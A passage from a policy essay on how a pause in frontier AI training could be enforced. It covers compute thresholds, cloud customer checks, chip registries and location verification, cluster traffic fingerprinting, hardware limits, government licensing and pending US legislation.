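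The European, California and New York laws all let a company keep training past the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would forbid training runs above a set size. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴, which this cluster would pass in about seven hours.

The estimate doesn't have to be very precise. If the share in use were 30 or 50 percent, the total would be 2.3 or 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still well above 10²⁶. Sometimes an inspector doesn't need to know the share at all. Even at full speed, 100,000 chips can perform only 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so a reliable record of chips and dates is enough to prove that a run stayed below 10²⁷. To prove that it stayed below 10²⁶, a company would need to reveal more about what the chips were doing.

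An agreement also has to define what counts as an operation. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two companies could report very different totals for similar work. American export controls adjust for this by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

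### Reports of large runs

The least intrusive measure is to require developers to report their large training runs. President Biden's 2023 order did this and also covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. The cluster in the example has a maximum of exactly 10²⁰. The order used the government's power under the Defense Production Act to demand information from industry. A president could use that power again. Companies in a voluntary pause could also agree by contract to report to an auditor, which would require no new law.

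Reports reveal only what a company admits. They still help with enforcement because secretly breaking a voluntary pause may be legal, but knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime. An auditor can also compare a report with electricity bills and chip purchases.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider's billing records already show who is paying, for how many chips and for how long. The provider could also verify who owns each customer, add up its chip-hours and alert the enforcer when the total could exceed the cap. Banks run similar "know your customer" checks to catch money laundering. But if a customer rents 50,000 chips from each of two providers, each provider sees only half of its usage, so someone has to combine the records.

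American law has only recently begun to restrict rented computing power as it restricts chip exports. In 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided that export controls did not cover providing computing power remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, narrows that exemption. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if they know it will supply more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or certain other countries.

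A threshold of 12 million TPP is low by frontier standards. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so 12 million TPP is about 760 chips. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, those chips would take more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

Two features of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access to advanced chips would be useful in a pause. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share work as a single system, so a provider can't stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several buildings. The rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires "robust due diligence" into customers' direct and indirect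 owners. A pause agreement would need the same requirement for subsidiaries.

The November rule also formally rescinded a Biden administration rule that had come closer to regulating training itself. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, included a warning to cloud providers about helping certain foreign customers train controlled models, but the government never enforced it.

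None of these rules requires a cloud provider to monitor an American developer that trains its models in the United States. Signatories could authorize their providers to share usage records, but a general duty to report domestic customers would probably need a new statute. Providers can add up chip-hours without reading anyone's data. To tell whether a job is training or inference, they would have to inspect it more closely, and hospitals, banks and other customers have good reasons to object to that.

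Customer checks also can't cover a company that is its own provider. Google, Meta and xAI train in data centers they control, so an outside auditor would have to collect the same records from inside the company. Anthropic has rented much of its compute from Amazon and Google, but Google is also a competitor, so it shouldn't decide whether Anthropic has broken a pause.

### Chip registries and location checks

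A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory onward. Inspectors could compare the registry with the chips in a signatory's buildings and ask about any that were missing. Manufacturers would supply the sales records, and an auditor or a government agency would maintain the registry. Signatories could agree to disclose their own purchases, but a complete registry would need a law that also bound resellers and other buyers.

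Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Manufacturers' records would presumably fill many of the gaps.

A registry can become outdated as soon as someone moves a chip. Location verification checks a chip's position by timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within four milliseconds of the server sending the number is at most about 400 kilometers away. Delays along the route can make a chip appear farther from the server than it is, but not nearer.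 The method can show that a chip isn't in China, for example, but it can't show which of two neighboring data centers in Virginia holds the chip or whether the chip is training a model.

Companies could probably introduce such checks fairly soon. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate what country the chips are in.

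### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking, mainly to stop smuggling into China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

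The House included the act in its final version of the annual defense policy bill, along with two other export-control bills. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the bill's negotiated text the day before. Lawmakers' support for the controls had grown after they questioned Nvidia's chief executive at a hearing about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, to remove a similar measure from the defense bill.

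The committee's March version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. Commerce could choose location signals or settle for periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so a company expecting an inspector could move the evidence beforehand. The same objection applies to inspections during a pause.

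The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips.

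The Senate also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act unanimously in May, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The act would create a program at the Bureau of Industry and Security to encourage whistleblowers to report illegal exports, but the program would offer nothing to an engineer who reported a secret training run in Texas.

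The March version of the Chip Security Act wouldn't cover that run either, because the chips never left the United States. It could still help a pause indirectly, because once manufacturers have built a tracking mechanism for exported chips, an agreement could require signatories to use it on all their chips, including those at home.

### Fingerprinting a data center's traffic

Counting and locating chips leaves open what they are doing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check this from outside the machines. They designed a device that sits on every data connection between a cluster and the outside world. The check has four steps:

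1. The device computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving the cluster. It sends only the hashes to the auditor.
2. The company stores the original data.
3. The auditor later picks some hashes at random, and the company has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. That facility repeats the computation to see whether the declared model and inputs produce the recorded output.

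The auditor never reads the data, and the company can't change it afterwards without changing the fingerprint. Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data there is.

This wouldn't directly stop a company from training a forbidden model inside the cluster, but it is meant to make it very hard to get the results out undetected. If the company used the forbidden model to answer customers, the answers wouldn't match those of the model it had declared.

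Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other's components are sending, so the company can confirm that the auditor receives only hashes, and the auditor can confirm that the device is working properly. The device also standardizes the timing and labeling of the traffic, which makes it harder to hide messages in either. The company could still hide some information inside a model's ordinary answers, which Cankaya and colleagues consider the main unsolved problem. The scheme also needs physical monitoring of the building to rule out unrecorded connections.

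So far this is a design with a feasibility estimate, and Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet tested the complete system on real hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They cite existing equipment that runs at such speeds, and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

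Signatories could install the device by agreement, but a government would need a law allowing continuous inspection to impose it. Either way, the company has to store the original data for as long as the auditor may ask for it. That could conflict with contracts that forbid AI companies from keeping customers' conversations, even if no auditor ever reads those conversations.

### Chips that report or limit their own work

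Chips themselves could provide evidence of a breach. Some current chips, including the H100, can already sign a statement about their own software and settings, a process called attestation. A more advanced chip might attest that it had been used in a training run of a given size. This would detect a breach directly, even in a data center the company owned, but chipmakers would have to build in the function and an auditor would have to trust it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique can reliably show that a powerful adversary hasn't tampered with a chip during design or manufacture.

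Chips could also enforce a limit without waiting for an inspector. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, made this part of their "Compute Pause Button", a plan to stop training above a threshold worldwide. They combine hardware limits with tracking of chips and users, export controls and production quotas. Their four hardware mechanisms are:

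- **FLOP caps:** tamper-proof limits on how much computation the hardware can do.
- **Offline licensing:** chips that stop working without a valid license, which they can check without an internet connection.
- **Fixed sets:** chips that can exchange data at high speed only within a preset group.
- **Model locking:** restrictions on where a model can run.

If offline licenses lasted 30 days and the issuer stopped renewing them, every affected chip would shut down within a month. But the company would also lose the chips it uses to serve customers, unless the license could distinguish inference from training. Fixed sets, which limit how many chips can be closely connected, suit a pause better because a large training run needs many connected chips, while most inference can run on smaller groups.

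Al Ramiah and colleagues describe how these parts could fit together, but they did not build or test them, and they acknowledge that some, particularly the hardware, aren't ready. Adding new functions to millions of chips already in use would be difficult. A licensing system also concentrates power dangerously, because anyone who stole the issuer's keys or took control of the issuer might be able to shut down much of an industry. A private agreement could cover signatories' future purchases, but making every manufacturer include such controls would need legislation, and probably treaties with other chipmaking countries.

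### Refusal of supply

The most severe measure on this list is to stop supplying chips to a company that breaks the pause. Unlike the others, it is a penalty and doesn't detect breaches, so it depends on someone else proving that one occurred. The penalty would fit the offense because a company that cheats gains a few months' lead, and going without new chips for a similar time could erase that lead.

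How fast a cutoff works depends on who owns the chips. A cloud provider can cut off a customer within hours. If Nvidia refused to sell more chips to the company in the example, the company could still finish the run with the 100,000 it already has. Google designs its own AI chips, so a refusal by Nvidia would hurt it less than one by TSMC.

An American supplier can usually decide for itself whom to sell to, but rivals that jointly asked Nvidia to cut off a competitor would risk an antitrust suit for an illegal boycott. It would be safer for each signatory to add a term to its own supply contracts that suspends deliveries if an independent auditor finds a breach. Suppliers would need a reason to accept such a term, since enforcing it could cost them billions of dollars in sales. Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but it has no clause like this. The government can block many chip exports,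 but export controls don't apply to a sale in California to a Californian company.

### Finding hidden data centers

All these measures work best on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements and sorted them by three tasks: preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. The proposals focus mostly on monitored chips. But as violations require less compute, finding hidden chips becomes impossible before the other two tasks do.

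The table combines their findings on facility size with the training formula, assuming that chips equivalent to the H100 run for 90 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

| Chips | Power needed | FLOP in 90 days | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Satellites usually find it by its cooling equipment |
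| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | 3.1 × 10²³ | Fits in a 12-meter container |

The limit of about 10,000 chips comes largely from one study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the study assumed that nobody was hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if someone tried to hide it.

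*How to Catch a GPU* analyzes the technical feasibility of agreements between countries, but does not test it experimentally. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, consumer graphics chips, and how to respond when an inspector finds a violation. In a pause among American companies, an undeclared site of 10,000 chips would need suppliers, electricity, staff and several hundred million dollars, all of which would leave traces in the company's accounts. The greater danger is probably that a company would use declared chips for undeclared work. Companies can also divide a training run among several sites, so any cap has to apply to all of a company's chips together.

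### How better algorithms weaken a cap

A cap on compute gets weaker as researchers learn to train equally good models with less of it. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work by Ho and colleagues, who estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today will, after *t* months, take

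10²⁷ × 2^(−*t*/8) FLOP.

After a six-month pause, training the same model would take about 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that used the full 10²⁷ FLOP allowed by the cap could therefore train a model that would have needed 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the pause began. The figure would be 2.3 × 10²⁷ at the faster rate in the range and 1.3 × 10²⁷ at the slower one. After two years at the eight-month rate, training the original model would take 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an eighth of the cap.

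The estimate comes from models released up to 2023 and mostly concerns pretraining. Progress could be faster now that AI does much of the research. If the halving time had shortened to four months, training the original model would take 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after six months. But a pause might slow this progress by preventing large experiments.

Companies can improve a model without a large training run, for example by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer. A cap on training wouldn't limit those gains, so an agreement would also need a rule on compute shares or the age of models.

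For a six-month pause, the signatories could compensate for better algorithms by setting the compute cap lower at the start. A pause lasting years would be much harder to enforce. If the compute needed to train a given model halves every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 3.1 × 10²⁵ in about 40 months. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can do that much in 90 days, and satellites start to miss data centers smaller than that. Faster chips would shorten the 40 months.

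Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a model trained with less compute matched an earlier one on a broad set of tests. In the EU, the Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a new law. A voluntary agreement would have to give someone similar authority at the outset, because a company about to start a run just below the threshold would have a strong reason to vote against lowering it.

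## Government licensing

Chip records can show that a forbidden training run has begun, but someone still needs the power to stop it. Under a licensing system, a company needs official permission before it begins an activity, and the government can suspend or withdraw that permission. If federal law required a license for frontier training, a company that trained without one would be breaking the law even if it had never promised to pause.

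Several kinds of oversight resemble licensing but are weaker, because a company can comply with all of them and still start a training run whenever it likes. Registration lets the government know which companies and models exist. Reporting duties, which some states and the European Union already impose, let it learn about risks and accidents. Mandatory testing before release lets an assessor examine a finished model, and the government may then be able to keep that model off the market. Liability makes a company pay for harm afterwards, but it deters little if the harm is more than the company could pay for.

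Under a licensing system, a company has to wait for government approval before it starts a training run. An understaffed agency will therefore delay runs, whereas without licensing it will miss some, because companies can train until the government intervenes.

### How a license could enforce a pause

In the earlier example, a company promised not to start a run above 10²⁷ FLOP before July 1 and then started one in March. In this version, federal law requires a license for any run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

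1. The company applies before training, based on the compute it plans to use, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The law has to count linked runs and later training stages together, or the company could split one large run into several small ones.
2. The agency grants the license on conditions, such as secure storage of model weights and regular records of chip use. One condition repeats the company's promise: no run above 10²⁷ FLOP before July 1.
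3. Inspectors visit the data centers and read the job records. The company can't ask them to leave, as Anthropic could ask METR.
4. When the inspectors find the March run, the agency suspends the license. Federal agencies normally have to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply first, but the Administrative Procedure Act makes exceptions for willful violations and for public safety.
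5. If the company keeps training, the agency asks a federal judge for an injunction. Executives who defy it risk fines and jail for contempt of court.
6. The company faces penalties for the original breach, from fines to permanent loss of the license.

Once a company's promise to pause is a condition of its government license, its rivals can't release it from that promise. This also avoids most of the antitrust problem, because each company owes the duty to the government and not to its competitors.

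A suspension can deter cheating better than a fine because it takes away most of what the company would gain, whereas a fine has to outweigh that gain. If the agency halted a run on 100,000 H100 chips after ten days, the company would have completed about 3.5 percent of the 10²⁷ FLOP it needed.

The agency could threaten a larger penalty if the license also covered serving customers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so a month offline would cost it about $5.6 billion. That is more than the $4 billion penalty needed to deter a company that would gain $2 billion from a violation and has an even chance of getting caught. But the company would know that the agency would hesitate to cut off hospitals, banks and other customers, so a threat to suspend only the right to train would be more credible.

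### What the license covers

| Licensed activity | What the government could stop | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A large run before it begins | Sell existing models and use them for research |
| Internal use | Use of a new model inside the company | Train the model |
| Release | Sales and public access | Train the model and use it internally |
| Data centers | Construction or operation of a large site | Train at sites that have a license, unless its terms forbid it |

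If the government required a license only for release, the company could start its training run in March and finish it later in the year without applying for one. It could then use the new model to design the next one and apply for a license to sell that instead. The company would lose revenue from the unreleased model, which might eventually make the strategy too expensive. But a company that earns billions from its older models could afford to wait, and it would gain the research lead that a pause is supposed to prevent.

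A licensing system can enforce a pause on training only if it requires a license for training. Requiring a license for internal use as well would cover models that a company had trained secretly or finished just before the pause began. Data center licenses would mostly help with detection, because the largest sites are hard to hide and operators would have to let inspectors in.

### Airplanes and nuclear reactors

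Aviation has something close to a license for release. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner's design, the factory's production system and each individual aircraft. A manufacturer can design an airliner and build a prototype without the FAA's permission, but needs an experimental certificate to fly it. The manufacturer submits engineering analysis and the results of ground and flight tests to get the design certified.

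The FAA can also ground aircraft it has already approved. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, then grounded it for 20 months after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The agency has even limited how fast an industry leader can build. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month, and did not raise the cap until October 2025. The cap is a useful precedent for pacing AI development, though inspectors can count airplanes far more easily than they can measure AI progress.

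Nuclear licensing starts earlier, because a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a reactor as well as to operate it, although one combined license can now cover both. The applicant must provide a detailed safety analysis covering possible accidents, and the commission's staff and an independent advisory committee review it. The commission can order an operating plant to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom. It also licenses the possession of nuclear fuel, much as an AI agency might license large collections of chips.

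The U.S. systems for licensing aircraft and nuclear reactors took decades to develop. Federal licensing of aircraft began in the 1920s, and Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after a midair collision over the Grand Canyon. Congress let private companies own reactors in 1954, but the agency that licensed them also promoted nuclear power until 1975. Reactor applications are still slow and expensive. NuScale, a designer of small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about six years to certify the design.

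An AI agency would have much less evidence to judge than an aircraft regulator does. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, but METR's reviewers weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk in Anthropic's models. An agency that only enforced a cap on compute could start much sooner, because it wouldn't need to decide whether a model was safe.

### Early proposals

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to take the license away. Microsoft proposed licensing the data centers that run highly capable models. That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of models like GPT-4.

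Later bills were narrower. A bill that U.S. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2023 included a certification system for "critical-impact" AI. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, introduced in 2024 by Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues, proposed a safety review office in the Commerce Department. Neither bill became law.

### Amodei's two plans

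Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed regulation modeled on the FAA. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could run the tests or authorize and inspect private testers. The government could then block or reverse a model's release, but only over those four risks and with protections against political favoritism.

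This plan could not have enforced a pause, because it gave the government power over deployment but not training. Amodei thought stronger measures might be necessary if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes the company's bill as applying only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake.

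*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that by November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as releases. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Parekh describes the fifth principle, pacing, as a set of capability thresholds. The government would block training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

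This comes much closer to a license for training, but the outline doesn't clearly require a company to wait for approval before it starts. If the company can begin once it has finished its assessment, the government has only a veto, which it must act quickly to use. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules in most areas. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

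### Senator Sanders's bill

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban, a pause and a permit system. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had established rules and a review process. A company that violated the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution, and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison.

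Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) thinks the bill would in effect require a permit to work on advanced AI at all. The agency's head would have complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure and could adjust the definition of "advanced" as the technology changed. Employees could face 10-year bans from the industry.

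These terms supply every part of enforcement that the companies' own promises lack. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says the bill would hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their past commitments to stop if safeguards fell behind. But the bill defines superintelligence very broadly, to include systems that match human performance across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. That arguably describes some models already on sale. And because the pause lasts until the new agency is ready, a president who opposed the agency could prolong the pause by appointing nobody, or end it early by approving weak rules.

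Sanders had also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. It would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safety legislation. Companies could keep training in their existing data centers, so the bill would limit their growth without stopping their current work.

### Bills to review or shut down models

On September 29, the day six companies signed the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz objected. A single objection blocks such a request, so the episode doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

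Warner had introduced a related bill in July. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) says the bill would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before putting the models on the market. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at dangerous tasks, not by its training compute. That definition is reasonable for examining a finished model, but a company can't know before training whether its model will meet it. The minimum fine would be $100,000 for each day a model remained available in violation of the rules. At that rate, the fines would take about 55 years to reach the $2 billion the company gained in the earlier example.

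Hawley and Blumenthal have replaced their 2023 framework with a more detailed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would create an Energy Department program to evaluate advanced AI. The bill carries a fine of at least $1 million a day and is still in committee, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September.

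Some other proposals use the word "license" or come close to it without licensing training:

- The FRONTIER Act would license the independent organizations that check developers, not the developers themselves, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026).
- A House "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
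- Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act failed in September when he too sought unanimous consent, as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports.

On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan compromise bill within a week. Negotiators wanted the bill to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

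### The new Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new majority will decide which bills get hearings and votes, and a spokesperson for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has said AI will be a top priority. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has already published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

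In 2027, Congress seems more likely to attach reporting duties or tests to a must-pass bill than to require a license for training. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects vetoes and thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction.

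### Emergency powers

The AI Futures Project claims that the government could already make companies pace development with "essentially no further preparation". This claim is mainly about practical feasibility. The group acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and so might an agency with the power to compel audits. It mentions the Defense Production Act only in passing, as a possible way to control the supply of compute.

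The act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense, which it defines broadly. A president might therefore argue that AI agents threaten critical infrastructure and order data centers to use their chips for defensive work or existing services instead of training. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act for nearly the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of its models.

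This use of the act raises serious legal doubts. Congress wrote the allocation power mainly to get the military what it needs. Before using it to control the general civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without significant disruption to that market. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could use an old law to restructure a major industry. A company ordered to stop training would surely cite that case and *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

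Even if the order survived in court, willfully disobeying it would carry a criminal penalty of at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The prison term and the possibility of an injunction would worry executives much more than the fine. Congress also has to keep renewing most of the act's powers.

Other emergency laws fit a domestic pause even less well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a threat that comes largely from abroad and covers transactions involving foreign interests, so it would be hard to apply to an American company training on its own chips in Texas. The Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, but a data center can keep training without an outside connection.

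An emergency order might still help companies that already wanted to pause, because they could obey it together without suing. It would be least reliable against a company determined to continue, since that company would have a strong case for getting a judge to block it.

### Regulatory capture and entrenchment

When David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, he wrote that a refusal would expose their statements as a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season ploy, as Berkowitz reports. Applied to licensing, the charge of regulatory capture has four steps:

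1. Large companies can afford a license more easily than small ones.
2. The leading developers know the most about AI, so they will have great influence over the rules.
3. They will use that influence to keep competitors out.
4. Their calls for regulation are therefore really a bid for market power.

The first step depends on where the threshold is. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100 chips takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour. A $5 million application would add less than 4 percent to that, but one as expensive as NuScale's would cost more than three times as much as the training. Exempting small developers therefore isn't enough by itself, because a complicated process could still exclude a well-funded newcomer.

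The second step is largely right. The first regulator of nuclear power also promoted it, and the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government and "not AI companies" (ARI, 2026). Many of these groups want stricter rules than the industry does, so the demand for regulation doesn't come only from companies that might profit.

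The effect on competition depends on what the rules require. A cap on training stops the leaders from moving further ahead and lets smaller companies train up to the same limit. But it stops newcomers from overtaking the leaders, who keep their customers and reputations during the pause. A license that only the current leaders could obtain would be much worse for competition than a cap that applied to everyone.

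The conclusion doesn't follow even if the first three steps are true, because a company can sincerely fear an accident and also profit from the rules that prevent one. Anthropic's delay in pretraining partly meets Sacks's challenge because the company acted without a law, but the delay was a small sacrifice. A company's motives don't determine whether a license would work, and Congress can adopt licensing without accepting the company's draft.

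### Expertise, speed and political abuse

Another objection is that an agency can't judge models it doesn't understand, and that the people who do understand them can earn far more at AI companies. This is a serious problem for a license that depends on proof of safety, but it matters less for a temporary cap, because inspectors only have to establish how many chips the company used, for how long and on what. The agency could also hire outside testers, as Amodei and the FRONTIER Act propose, but the 737 MAX shows why it would need enough experts of its own to check their work.

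Critics also say that licensing is too slow for a technology that changes every few months. If the agency takes a year to review an application, the model may be obsolete before training begins. Delay does less harm during a pause, because the purpose is to wait. But when the pause is due to end, a slow agency could keep safe projects waiting and turn a six-month halt into an indefinite one. The law could set a deadline for decisions, but it would have to specify what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval would encourage companies to overload the agency with paperwork, while automatic refusal would let the agency extend the pause by doing nothing.

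The danger of political abuse is harder to answer. A government that can withhold permission to train can punish a company for its politics or reward a friendly one. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. The administration's review of models before release was officially voluntary, but in August Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards for judging models' risks (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

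A licensing law could restrain some of this by requiring published criteria, written reasons and quick court appeals. Amodei calls for a well-defined administrative process for the same reason. The AI Futures Project points out that a numerical limit on compute applies equally to every company, while officials can skew a judgment about risk without leaving much proof of bias. That is another reason to base a license for a pause on compute, although officials could still enforce the limit against only some companies.

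### Open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models publish their weights so that anyone can download and run them. An agency can order a company to stop offering a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. It would therefore have reason to be much stricter with open models before release. If it refused to license most of them, researchers and small businesses would depend more on a few closed companies.

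A license required only for training would treat open and closed developers alike and wouldn't affect published models. Open developers below the threshold wouldn't need a license, and a pause would give them time to catch up with the leaders. Licensing would harm open developers mainly if it covered the release of models, which a pause on training doesn't require.

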